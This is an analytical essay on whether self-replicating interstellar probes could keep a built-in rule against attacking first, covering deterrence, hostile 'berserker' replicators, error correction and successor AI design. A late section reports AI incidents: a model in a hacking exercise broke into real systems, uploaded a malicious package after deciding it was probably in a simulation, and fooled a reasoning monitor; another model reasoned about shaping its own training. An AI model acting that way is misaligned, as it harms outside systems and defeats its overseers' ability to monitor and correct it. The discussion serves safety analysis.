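Vacuum decay is a more serious exception. Some physicists think that empty space could collapse into a state of lower energy, and that the collapse would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger it, scattering habitats across space would not protect them. Nobody would gain any resources, so conquest could remain unprofitable even if a small civilization could destroy all its neighbours. A non-aggression commitment would be valuable in that case because defences would be useless, but it would have to bind everyone able to start a collapse.

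### Between neighbouring stars

The first colonies that seeds from Earth establish would be much closer together than Millidge's two galaxies, so the table applies the earlier formulas to shorter distances.

| Distance (light years) | Age of targeting information when a laser hits | Array needed for an Earth-sized spot | Warning of a launch at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
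| 10 | 20 years | 10 km | 13 months | 37 days |
| 100 | 200 years | 100 km | 11 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 1,000 km | 111 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million | 5 million years | 2.5 million km | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

At ten light years, a habitat has only twenty years to move from where the attacker saw it. It would have to be able to change its speed by about 1.5 kilometres per second to be as safe from a laser powered by one Sun-like star as the earlier habitat was from a whole galaxy's lasers. That is possible, but doing so often would use a lot of fuel. Defence may keep some advantage between neighbouring stars, though much less than between galaxies.

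Wiblin expects the universe to end up stably divided, with each galaxy belonging to whoever settled it first. War is more likely while rival settlers still share a galaxy, which would be the case if Earth's own colonies became rivals.

Rivals also have to agree on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Townsend's *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* argues that states wrongly see the space around Earth as favouring attack, and that this belief pushes them into self-defeating policies. Colonies could make the same mistake. Even where defence has the advantage, that doesn't make a pledge easier to believe if the other side thinks a surprise attack would succeed.

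### From landing to maturity

A newly landed seed has all its equipment in a few places on a body whose orbit anyone can predict. Hoang and Loeb (2020), in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, calculated that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect an object about 400 metres across entering the solar system at a tenth of light speed when it was 100 AU away, which would give five days' warning. An object half a metre wide would have to come within about 1 AU to be detected. The warning would then be 75 minutes at a tenth of light speed and 55 seconds at nine tenths.

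At this stage a colony gives up almost nothing by pledging not to attack, since it has little to attack with, but its survival depends on its neighbours' restraint. A large expander nearby gives up a lot by holding back, because the colony's star is easy to take now and will be much harder to take later. If the expander is already dispersed and well defended, it has little to fear from letting the colony grow, so its motive for attacking would be gain.

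Fear is a stronger motive between two young colonies. Korhonen thinks the most dangerous neighbour may be a civilization that can build fast spacecraft but still lives in a single system, because it can do great harm and is easy to destroy. Between two such colonies, each able to destroy the other's few settlements, a pledge is hardest to believe and most dangerous to keep. Designers could shorten this vulnerable period by having each seed build sensors and scattered backups before it builds launchers, which double as weapons. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly put backups in random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years.

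A mature colony gives up very little by pledging not to attack another mature colony. Strikes on a dispersed civilization would usually fail, which in Ou's model removes the reason to attack out of fear. If the mature colony finds a young one, however, keeping the pledge again means giving up a lot.

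## Defence against hostile replicators

A seed that is forbidden to attack first still needs a way to survive an attack. The worst enemy its designers can plan for is a berserker, a machine built to destroy civilizations, because nobody can bargain with it and it may not be deterred by losing copies of itself. But weapons that could stop a berserker could also destroy a peaceful neighbour, who has no way of knowing whom they are meant for.

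### The berserker hypothesis

The name "berserker" comes from science fiction. In Saberhagen's *Without a Thought* (1963), a vast, uncrewed fortress still follows its long-dead makers' order to destroy all life. The fortress remains from a war between unknown empires, and its tactics are unpredictable. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* lists earlier machines of this kind, including one in a 1948 story by Theodore Sturgeon.

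The physicist and novelist David Brin took berserkers seriously in a 1983 survey of explanations for the lack of signs of alien civilizations. Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) quotes his conclusion that only "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust", in which settlers ruin the worlds they colonize, fit both the observations and a principle he called non-exclusivity. This principle is roughly that an explanation should not depend on every civilization behaving alike. Berserkers, the "Deadly Probes", satisfy it because a single civilization that builds them could silence all the others.

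In a popular essay, *Xenology: The Science of Asking Who's Out There*, Brin describes two ways deadly self-replicating probes could be released. Somebody might let them loose by accident, or a paranoid species might send them out deliberately to home in on new radio signals and bomb the source. He credits the second version to the novelist Gregory Benford. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) used game theory to analyse the deadly probes scenario in *Hunters in the dark*, a poster for a meeting of the Royal Astronomical Society.

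*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that the fear of creating berserkers might be enough to stop civilizations from sending out replicating probes, especially if visiting thousands of similar stars would teach them little. This explanation fails Brin's test because every civilization would have to be afraid. Forgan (2019) raises the same problem for any galactic ban on replicators in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*. Civilizations are not unified, and with good enough technology a few individuals could build a replicator illegally.

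### How many hunters it takes

A newcomer is easiest to stop before it replicates, so berserkers would do best to have sentries waiting in every system it might reach. If each sentry can detect a newcomer from 50 AU away, they would need at least eight sentries to watch a sphere 100 AU in radius, which extends well beyond the planets. That sphere has eight times the volume one sentry can watch.

That would take little material. Even if each probe weighed 500 tons, putting eight in each of the 10,000 or so systems within 100 light years would take 40 million tons, about as much as one asteroid 340 metres across. But the number of probes needed depends heavily on the detection range. With a range of 1 AU, each system would need at least a million. A newcomer could also hide among the outer comets, and covering a sphere 10,000 AU in radius would take eight million probes even at the longer range.

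### Why nothing has killed us

Our existence is evidence against berserkers as the main explanation for why we have not detected other civilizations. If berserkers had destroyed all the others, we would expect them to have destroyed us too. This argument assumes that they reached the solar system before we appeared, that they can recognize life or technology, and that they destroy it immediately.

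The last assumption is the weakest. Berserkers built to stop newcomers from replicating might have no reason to act yet, because nobody on Earth has launched a replicator. *low profile*, a 1996 mailing-list post, describes a tiny probe that has been hiding in our solar system for hundreds of millions of years, with orders to act only if something threatens its makers. Korhonen thinks a hostile civilization would make a serious mistake by waiting until its victims had technology. But waiting is less of a mistake if the berserkers are already in place and can catch the first replicator as it leaves.

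Berserkers that respond to radio might not have had time to reach us. Our signals have been spreading for about a century. A berserker based *d* light years away that travels at a fraction *v* of light speed would arrive *d*(1 + 1/*v*) years after the first broadcast. Our survival therefore rules out only bases within 9 light years if berserkers travel at a tenth of light speed, or within 50 if they travel at nearly light speed. However, berserkers that far apart would give a newcomer decades to spread, so they explain the silence less well.

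Berserkers might also leave gaps in their coverage. In the simulations in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), even the largest civilizations left wide spaces between their colonies, and small civilizations survived there. The simulated civilizations were not trying to exterminate everyone, though, so berserkers might leave fewer gaps.

Finally, the argument depends on how we reason from our own existence. Suppose that berserkers and some harmless explanation for the silence seem equally likely at first, and that berserkers would kill 99 of every 100 civilizations before they reached our stage. Under the self-indication assumption, a universe is more likely to be ours if it contains more observers like us, so the probability of berserkers falls to about 1 per cent. Under the self-sampling assumption, if we compare ourselves only with civilizations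 at our stage, the probability stays at 50 per cent, because all of those civilizations have survived whether or not berserkers exist.

The argument therefore works best against berserkers that kill any life they find. It does little against those that wait for replicators to appear before attacking, which are the greatest danger to a seed because its launch would provoke them.

### Predators and prey

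Forgan tested a different kind of hostile replicator, a predator that takes other probes apart and uses the material to copy itself. He placed 500 stars in the part of the Milky Way thought most suitable for life, linked neighbouring stars, and let prey and predators travel between them. If *R* is the number of prey at a star and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands, and travel between stars is left out, the main version of the model is

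d*R*/d*t* = 0.6*R*(1 − *R*/20) − 1.333*RP*

d*P*/d*t* = *RP* − *P*,

with time in millions of years. Prey multiply until they approach the 20,000 that a star can support, and predators eat them. Predators multiply when prey are plentiful and die out when they are scarce. The second equation balances at *R* = 1 and the first then gives *P* = 0.43, so each star ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 predators.

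In Forgan's model, the populations of predator and prey probes rise and fall about every nine million years before settling. When he let growth rates or resources vary from star to star, the total numbers kept oscillating. Many prey survived in every version, so he concluded that predators cannot explain why we see no probes. In the main version, however, predators keep the prey at 5 per cent of what their stars could support.

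Forgan's predators starve without prey, but a self-replicating machine can presumably also mine asteroids. When Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) added this food supply in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, the predators kept multiplying however few prey were left, and the prey died out, which would leave space full of predators.

Unarmed seeds might still survive at the frontier. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that predators also have to stop and replicate, so they travel no faster than their prey. If a predator first appears 10,000 years after the prey set out at half the speed of light, the leading prey stay 5,000 light years ahead of it. This lead protects only the seeds at the frontier, and only while there is empty space left to settle. It also depends on the predators coming from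 behind, as mutated copies of the seeds would, but alien berserkers could already be ahead.

### The security dilemma

Seeds that carry weapons may frighten peaceful neighbours, creating the security dilemma that Torres expected between colonies. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarizes the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence has the advantage and defensive weapons are recognizable, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming others.

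In space, defensive and offensive equipment are hard to tell apart. An interceptor is a fast projectile, and a telescope that watches for incoming attacks can also map a neighbour's habitats, which is the first thing an attacker needs to do. The distinction is even harder to draw with lasers. By the earlier figures, a laser array 1,000 kilometres wide can deflect a one-ton projectile half a light year from home, using about 9 per cent as much energy as the projectile carries. The same array could focus its beam on an Earth-sized planet 1,000 light years away.

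A colony could instead station small lasers far from home, close to the paths that projectiles would take. An array one kilometre wide can deflect the same projectile from 10 AU away, using less than 1 per cent as much energy as the projectile carries. At a planet ten light years away, its beam would be ten times as wide as Earth, so only about a hundredth of the light would hit the planet. But guarding every direction at half a light year from home would take about 40 million of these arrays. If the colony could synchronize them, they would again form a long-range weapon.

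### Four defensive postures

A seed's designers can choose among four postures, or combine them.

| Posture | Whom it deters | Use against a berserker | How it looks to a peaceful neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons | Nobody | Survivors must hide or flee | Least threatening, though any fast craft can be a missile |
| Local defence only | Those who want to take the colony's resources | Stops small attacks, but lets the berserker build up next door | Mildly threatening if the weapons have a short range |
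| Assured retaliation | Those with something to lose | Little, unless the berserker values its own survival | Threatening, especially to small colonies |
| Joint defence of others | Those who hope to pick off colonies one at a time | Good once it has attacked somebody | Like an armed alliance that might intervene anywhere |

A colony can arm itself for retaliation without appearing to prepare a first strike, because retaliation takes far fewer weapons. A first strike has to destroy nearly everything that could hit back, while a deterrent only has to threaten more damage than the attacker will accept. By Korhonen's standard, the prospect of losing between 1 and 10 per cent of everything is enough. Against a rival with a thousand systems, a colony would need enough weapons to destroy between 10 and 100 of them. The rival could still respond from at least 900, so the colony would be foolish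 to strike first. But the same force could wipe out a neighbour with only ten settlements.

Korhonen thinks that even irrationally aggressive civilizations can probably be deterred. This is doubtful for a berserker like Saberhagen's. Its makers are dead, so there is no homeland to threaten, and destroying some of its copies will not change its orders.

Joint defence works better because it does not depend on deterring the berserker. Suppose a berserker destroys a colony, then leaves at half the speed of light for another colony ten light years away. News of the attack arrives after ten years and the berserker after twenty, so the second colony has ten years to prepare. Korhonen doubts that allies could reach a victim in time to save it, but notes that peaceful civilizations would still have reason to unite against an aggressor. He cites simulations of international relations in which aggressors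 did worse in the long run than peaceful but vigilant groups.

An alliance also spreads mistakes, since one colony's false accusation could bring all its allies into a war. Outsiders cannot easily tell an alliance that only punishes attackers from an empire that falsely accuses its victims of attacking. Combining local defence using short-range weapons, a small retaliatory force and a duty to help victims would protect a seed better than any one of them, though it would alarm neighbours more than local defence alone.

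### A berserker that has not yet fired

In the hardest case, a colony sees machines replicating around a nearby star and suspects that they are berserkers. It could defeat them now but not later. Suppose that there is one machine at first, that the number doubles every year, and that the colony can destroy a thousand at once. The machines pass that number in ten years. If they are five light years away, the colony sees the first one after five years and its laser beams take another five to reach the machines, so it would have to fire as soon as it saw the first one. A thousand times as many weapons would give it only ten more years.

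The draft clause forbids using force against hostile replicators that have not yet attacked anybody. Launching replicators that lack the non-aggression rule breaks the clause, but does not justify force. Hostile replicators even own a star if they were the first to build working industry there.

An exception allowing attacks on suspected berserkers would be hard to limit to actual berserkers, even if every colony were honest. Suppose one in a thousand unfamiliar replicators is a berserker, and a colony has a test that detects every berserker but also flags 1 per cent of harmless replicators. Out of a thousand replicators, the test would flag the one berserker and about ten harmless ones. If the colony attacked all of them, about ten out of eleven strikes would hit harmless replicators.

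A dishonest colony could invoke the exception whenever it liked. *When is it right to fight?*, a speech by the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans, describes the same worry about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People were alarmed by the claim that a state may act in self-defence against a threat that is neither actual nor imminent, and be "the sole judge" of whether the threat is real. On Earth, a state can at least take its evidence to the Security Council first, but a colony with less than ten years to act cannot wait for a verdict from colonies decades away.

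The colony could defend itself without a general exception by putting industry and sentries in the empty systems around it before anyone else arrives. Those systems would be its own, so the clause would let it dismantle any machine that entered and ignored a warning. At eight sentries per system this might not take many resources, but it would look like a land grab to other civilizations.

The clause could also treat all copies of a machine as one party, as long as they still follow the same orders. If a berserker had destroyed a civilization anywhere, every colony that learned of this could attack the berserker's copies on sight. Colonies would then be acting on a past attack, which others could check, rather than on a guess about the future. A seed that merely shared the berserker's designers would keep its protection.

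This still leaves the first victim exposed. How much that matters depends on whose losses count. Let *L* be the loss from leaving a real berserker alone and *C* the harm from striking an innocent party, including any war that follows. Striking is better if the probability that the machines are berserkers exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *C* equals the loss of ten systems and an unopposed berserker would eventually destroy a thousand, the threshold is 1 per cent. If joint defence would stop the berserker after it had destroyed one system, the threshold is 91 per cent. Makers who care about the whole lineage can then do without the exception, although the colony next to the berserker might want it.

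The calculation fails if the berserker attacks nobody until it outnumbers all the colonies together. Joint defence would then come too late, and the berserker would know from a published rule against striking first that it could safely wait.

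## Whether a built-in commitment lasts

The non-aggression rule will hold when colonies meet an alien expander, perhaps 200 million years from now, only if the seeds preserve its text, interpret it as intended, and are still disposed to obey it. Each of these can fail on its own. For example, a colony might understand the draft clause exactly and still build a successor that ignores it.

### Preserving the text

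Computers store text as bits (ones and zeros), and radiation or wear occasionally flips one. Suppose the rule and its commentary fill a million bits, about 20,000 words, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each century. After a million years, a single copy would have about 10,000 wrong bits.

If the seed keeps three copies, it can compare them bit by bit once a century and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. An error gets through only if the same bit flips in at least two copies between repairs. If *p* is the chance that a given bit flips in one copy during a century, the probability of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about three in a trillion. Over a million bits and 10,000 centuries, the chance of at least one lasting error is about 3 per cent. Without the repairs, about 290 bits would be wrong in the majority reading by the end.

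| Copies | Repairs | Chance of any error in a million years | In 200 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every century | 3% | Over 99% |
| 3 | Every year | 0.03% | 6% |
| 5 | Every century | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 7 | Every century | Less than 1 in a trillion | Less than 1 in 10 billion |

This is a simple form of digital error correction, and engineers have codes that need much less storage. A computer can protect its calculations similarly by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

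These figures assume that errors strike each copy independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy stored in it, so the copies have to be kept far apart. Error correction protects only against accidents. If a colony decides to rewrite all its copies, error correction will preserve the new version just as well.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and that developers eventually learn to give it the goals they intend. They consider the argument solid on preserving information, but they are less sure that the AI would stay loyal, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization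 that stays on Earth and accepts complete stagnation.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which a colony near an expanding alien civilization would not have. They make an exception for aliens, who might be stronger at first contact. Stagnation would also be dangerous near a rival that was still improving its weapons. Their case for permanence is therefore weakest when a colony has alien neighbors, the main situation a non-aggression rule is meant for.

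### Errors in the machinery

A seed also has to copy its own hardware. Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that self-replicating probes would break down after a limited number of generations even if their software never changed. He compares them to living cells, in which structures called ribosomes build proteins, including those that make up new ribosomes. The error rate settles at a stable level if ribosomes are accurate enough, but otherwise each generation makes a worse one until the process collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. A probe's tools also make the next probe's tools, so small faults in cutting or welding could build up in the same way.

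Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which each generation works only 95 per cent as well as its parent. Copying takes 500 years at first, slows as quality falls, and stops when quality drops below 10 per cent, which happens after 45 generations (0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1). With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take 114,000, and the probes never get past 225 light years.

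The model always ends in collapse because of its assumption that quality always falls. Kowald accepts that engineers could prevent this with greater precision and more quality checks, but he thinks they would have no reason to. Builders with limited lifespans would want results soon, and a probe built to lower standards would be smaller and copy itself faster. Engineers who wanted a rule to last for millions of years would have a reason to prevent the decline. They could have each new machine check its parts against the stored design instead of against its parent, and calibrate its instruments using the wavelength of light from a chosen atom, which is the same around every star.

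Seeds could also avoid the problem by copying themselves less often. With the two rounds of replication that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed, even Kowald's probes would work 90 per cent as well as the originals. But fewer rounds mean longer journeys, and a trip to Andromeda at half the speed of light takes five million years. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) questions whether any material could survive even 10,000 years in transit, and whether a probe could make all its own parts without supplies from home. A seed must be able to replace worn-out memory to keep repairing its copies of the rule.

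A colony whose weapons still work but whose sensors have deteriorated might mistake a harmless visitor for an attacker. This is worse than a seed failing completely, which endangers no one.

### Interpreting the rule in new situations

The draft clause forbids destroying another party's people, minds or machines, or any part of a system that party has settled. Suppose a colony discovers slow-living aliens in the thin gas between the stars, and its fuel collectors are using up the gas they feed on. The aliens have settled no system, and the colony has not touched them, but they will starve. The clause was written without considering this case, so even a colony with a perfect copy of the text would have to decide for itself whether the clause applies.

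Finnveden and colleagues compare interpreting a written rule long after it was made to reading the Bible, whose writers did not record enough for anyone to work out what they would have thought about later technologies. The researchers propose preserving whole minds along with the text. These could be digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that had discussed difficult cases at length with the rule's authors. For each unclear case, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. Each copy would start from the same stored state, so earlier cases could not have changed its values.

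A judge still has to learn about the case, and whoever explains it can influence the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies of the judge, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them compare conclusions. Copies that know less could question those that know more, to check whether the extra information had changed their values. If the copies could not agree, the institution would choose an option that was certainly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best. The draft clause similarly forbids force when a colony is in doubt.

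Using several judges reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. If three judges each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they inherited the same misunderstanding, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many copies the colony consults. They would also depend on the same telescopes, so a faulty observation could mislead all of them.

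A deeper problem is that the concepts in a rule may stop fitting the world. The word "party" is clear enough when civilizations consist of separate individuals, but less clear if alien minds merge and divide. The judges would then have to decide what the rule's writers would have meant by a word that no longer had a definite meaning.

Finnveden and colleagues prefer one central source of interpretation where communication allows it, because separate interpreters could develop slightly different values and come into conflict. Signals would take too long to reach most colonies, so each of those would need its own judges. They also warn that repeatedly resetting a human mind could seriously wrong it, and that the same may be true of an AI.

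### Why a successor might not obey

Even a colony that understands the rule perfectly might not want its successors to follow it. Suppose a colony aims to settle as many stars as possible, subject to an absolute constraint against attacking first, and is designing a new AI to take over its work. It expects the new AI to settle 90 stars with the constraint and 100 without it. Building an AI without the constraint is not itself an attack, so the colony can leave the constraint out to settle more stars without ever breaking the rule itself.

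Designers could instead make peace the AI's goal. An AI with that goal has a reason to build successors that share it. But it may be willing to start a war to prevent more war. If a first strike would start one war but had a 20 per cent chance of preventing ten, it would prevent two on average, so an AI trying to minimise the number of wars would strike.

Under a verified successor rule, a colony could not build an AI until it had checked that the AI would obey the whole rule, including the duty to check its own successors. The draft clause bans launching replicators that lack the rule, but it does not stop a colony from redesigning the AI that runs its own factories.

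| Design | Does the AI have a reason to pass it on? | How it could still lead to a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute constraint | No, unless it also covers building successors | A successor without the constraint attacks |
| Goal of peace | Yes | The AI attacks to prevent a larger war |
| Constraint with a verified successor rule | It must pass it on, whatever its goals | The check misses a flaw |

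Combining the goal, the constraint and the check would be stronger than using any one alone. The goal would give the AI a reason to preserve the rule, the constraint would keep it from starting one war to prevent another, and the check would catch mistakes. But the check has to work on successors more capable than the system doing the checking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which approve successors similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An AI that acted only when it could prove an action was safe could not predict everything a more intelligent successor would do. It would have to reason in general terms that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only on proofs of safety, and anything the successor proves is true.

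The trouble comes from the claim that anything the successor proves is true. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods, so no consistent system can do this. This means the AI cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one that used a weaker system of proof, but each generation would then have to be weaker than the last. An AI that started ten levels above the weakest system could be redesigned only ten times.

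Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle, but they only partly solved the underlying problem and left open how an AI that reasons with probabilities should decide. In practice, a seed can avoid the problem by making an exact copy and comparing it with the original bit by bit. The problem returns when a colony wants to improve its AI, which it may have to do if its neighbours are improving theirs.

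In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for AI that reasons with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face. An ordinary agent may threaten to retaliate but find, once attacked, that retaliating is no longer worthwhile. An updateless agent would carry out the threat if committing to it in advance would have been worthwhile. By the same reasoning, it could keep a useful promise of peace without a separate constraint to enforce it.

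Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. This would be false if a rival attacked every colony containing a particular piece of code, regardless of what the colony did. In their most realistic version, each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also be able to judge how good its future choices will be before it knows what they are. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

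These assumptions are too strong for a colony that may redesign its entire mind. The proof also does not rule out an agent making a modification it is indifferent to. Demski and colleagues say that a desirable property will not generally preserve itself in isolation. Engineers would have to show that the whole design preserves itself, and nobody has done this for a realistic AI.

### Evidence from present AI systems

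Nobody has built an AI meant to keep a rule for millennia, but some recent failures show how a system can break a rule without rejecting it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to be simulated, with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

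In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had reasoned that doing this to the real repository would be wrong, but then decided it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions.

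Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, and in about 88 per cent when Anthropic added signs that it was. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

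The draft clause has a similar weakness because it permits force against an attack that is "on its way". A colony that has spent decades preparing for war might interpret unclear signals as an attack, just as the model interpreted signs of a real system as parts of a simulation. It could sincerely believe it was obeying the rule, even though the text and the definition had not changed. Rules that depend on a system's own judgment of the facts are therefore less secure than their wording suggests.

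The copies identified real systems much more often than the model that was absorbed in the task, which gives some support to the proposal for fresh judges. But the judges need to see the evidence itself. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. A colony's judges could make the same mistake if they relied on the colony's own account of why it needed to strike.

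The timing of a reminder also mattered. When Anthropic inserted one about which systems the model was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. This suggests that a colony should reread its rule immediately before using a weapon, and not rely on having read it when the crisis began.

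Finnveden and colleagues propose putting AI systems through many simulated crises in which they cannot tell whether they are being tested. But a seed that had been through thousands of simulated alien contacts might mistake a real one for another test. The rule should therefore apply whether or not the seed believes its surroundings are real.

These incidents are limited evidence about seeds. Anthropic had told the models to hack and had removed some of their usual safeguards. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to hide their actions. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Better training may reduce the problem further.

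Training can also change a system's disposition. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being asked, about how its actions will affect its later training. It may consider, for example, that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals.

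A seed that protected its non-aggression rule in this way would resist drift. But if training had given it a subtly different rule, it might protect that rule instead and still pass every test before launch. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI could misbehave only in situations that testers cannot fake. Being light years from its makers might be one of them. They suggest examining the AI's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but are uncertain how far future systems will allow this.

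Colonies that keep training their AI after landing face another source of drift, because training can favour some dispositions over others. Suppose 1 per cent of the versions a colony tries interpret "attack" too narrowly, and each round of training makes these versions 10 per cent more common relative to the rest. After two rounds they are still about 1 per cent, but after fifty they are 54 per cent, and a majority vote would support the wrong interpretation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A colony could use such measurements to detect the change early if it kept a copy it had not trained further for comparison.

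### The cost of permanence

The better these safeguards work, the longer they preserve any mistakes in the rule. The rule might leave out a kind of mind that deserves protection, or keep colonies from responding effectively to an enemy that has learned to exploit it. Finnveden and colleagues warn that making bad values permanent could be an existential catastrophe. They also point out that a society can keep incoherent values stable by preventing anyone from thinking about them too much. Fixing values early can remove useful options in later bargaining, too.

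They suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. For seeds, such an exception would be risky over long periods. If a colony had a 1 in 10,000 chance each century of wrongly deleting the rule through its amendment procedure, the chance of this happening would be 0.1 per cent within the first thousand years and 63 per cent within a million. The risk that at least one colony deletes the rule grows with the number of colonies.

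One compromise would be to allow amendments for the first thousand years and then make the rule permanent. Finnveden and colleagues similarly note that an institution can become more stable gradually as it learns. But a correction sent a thousand years after launch would take another thousand years to reach a seed travelling at half the speed of light, and another 99,000 years to reach one travelling at 99 per cent of light speed.

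A thousand years might be long enough for colonies to meet and learn from each other, but it probably isn't long enough for them to meet an alien expander. The designers would therefore have to make the rules for that encounter permanent without any experience of one.

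## Conflict among colonies that share an origin

Any colony will have neighbours that also came from Earth long before it meets aliens. Their seeds will have left with the same rule against attacking first, but the colonies will grow at different speeds around different stars, with no government above them.

### Deudney's case for staying home

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that space colonies would endanger humanity more than the disasters they are meant to protect it from. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists six threats from the book. The first, "malefic geopolitics", includes the tendency of different environments in space to produce different cultures. According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Deudney shared Torres's fear that settlers would diverge, perhaps into separate species, and thought the stronger might then exterminate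 the weaker.

Divergence could also remove a restraint on attack. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023) quotes Deudney's point that a human army releasing a disease deadly to all humans risks dying of it, a limit that disappears once the two sides differ biologically. The reviewer objects that smallpox devastated the Americas without any such divergence, and that the danger depends more on how fast defences develop. The equivalent weapon for machines is hostile software. A colony that writes a virus against a sister colony running the same code might infect itself, but this is less likely after a thousand years of separate redesign. Even with shared code, an attacker could protect itself by patching its own copy first.

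*Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* adds the worry that Earth could not stop a distant colony from building an unfriendly AI. Deudney proposed giving up settlement for at least several centuries. In a review of *Dark Skies*, Crawford (2022) replied that a world government could include colonies in a federation from the start. Crawford used Deudney's own measure of distance, the time a message takes to arrive. By that measure, the whole solar system is smaller than the thirteen American states were in 1787.

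This reply works only within the solar system. Colonies around different stars could share a constitution, but light delay would keep them from sharing a working legislature or court. Their federation would therefore amount to little more than a built-in rule.

The Space Review gives other reasons to doubt Deudney. Abundant energy and materials would make wars over resources obsolete, and people in fragile habitats would avoid provoking anyone. The second reason is weak, because fragile habitats also make a first strike more likely to succeed. The review also objects that Deudney never quantifies anything.

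### One breach among a million colonies

Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that every new colony increases the risk of disasters that spread by themselves, such as hostile replicators or vacuum decay, because any colony could start one. Spreading out protects a civilization from asteroids, which destroy one world at a time, but not from these disasters.

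The same reasoning applies to the non-aggression rule. Suppose a million colonies last for a thousand millennia, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per millennium of breaking the rule. That gives a billion chances for a breach. The probability of no breach is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of a billion, or about 37 per cent, so the probability of at least one is about 63 per cent.

| Chance of a breach per colony per millennium | At least one in a million years | At least one in 200 million years |
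|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 63% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.01% | 2% |

Stone concludes that a catastrophe is effectively certain over enough time. That follows only if the risk does not keep falling. If the one-in-a-billion chance fell by 1 per cent each millennium, the total risk over all time would equal that of only a hundred millennia at the starting rate. The chance of a breach ever occurring among a million colonies would then be less than 10 per cent.

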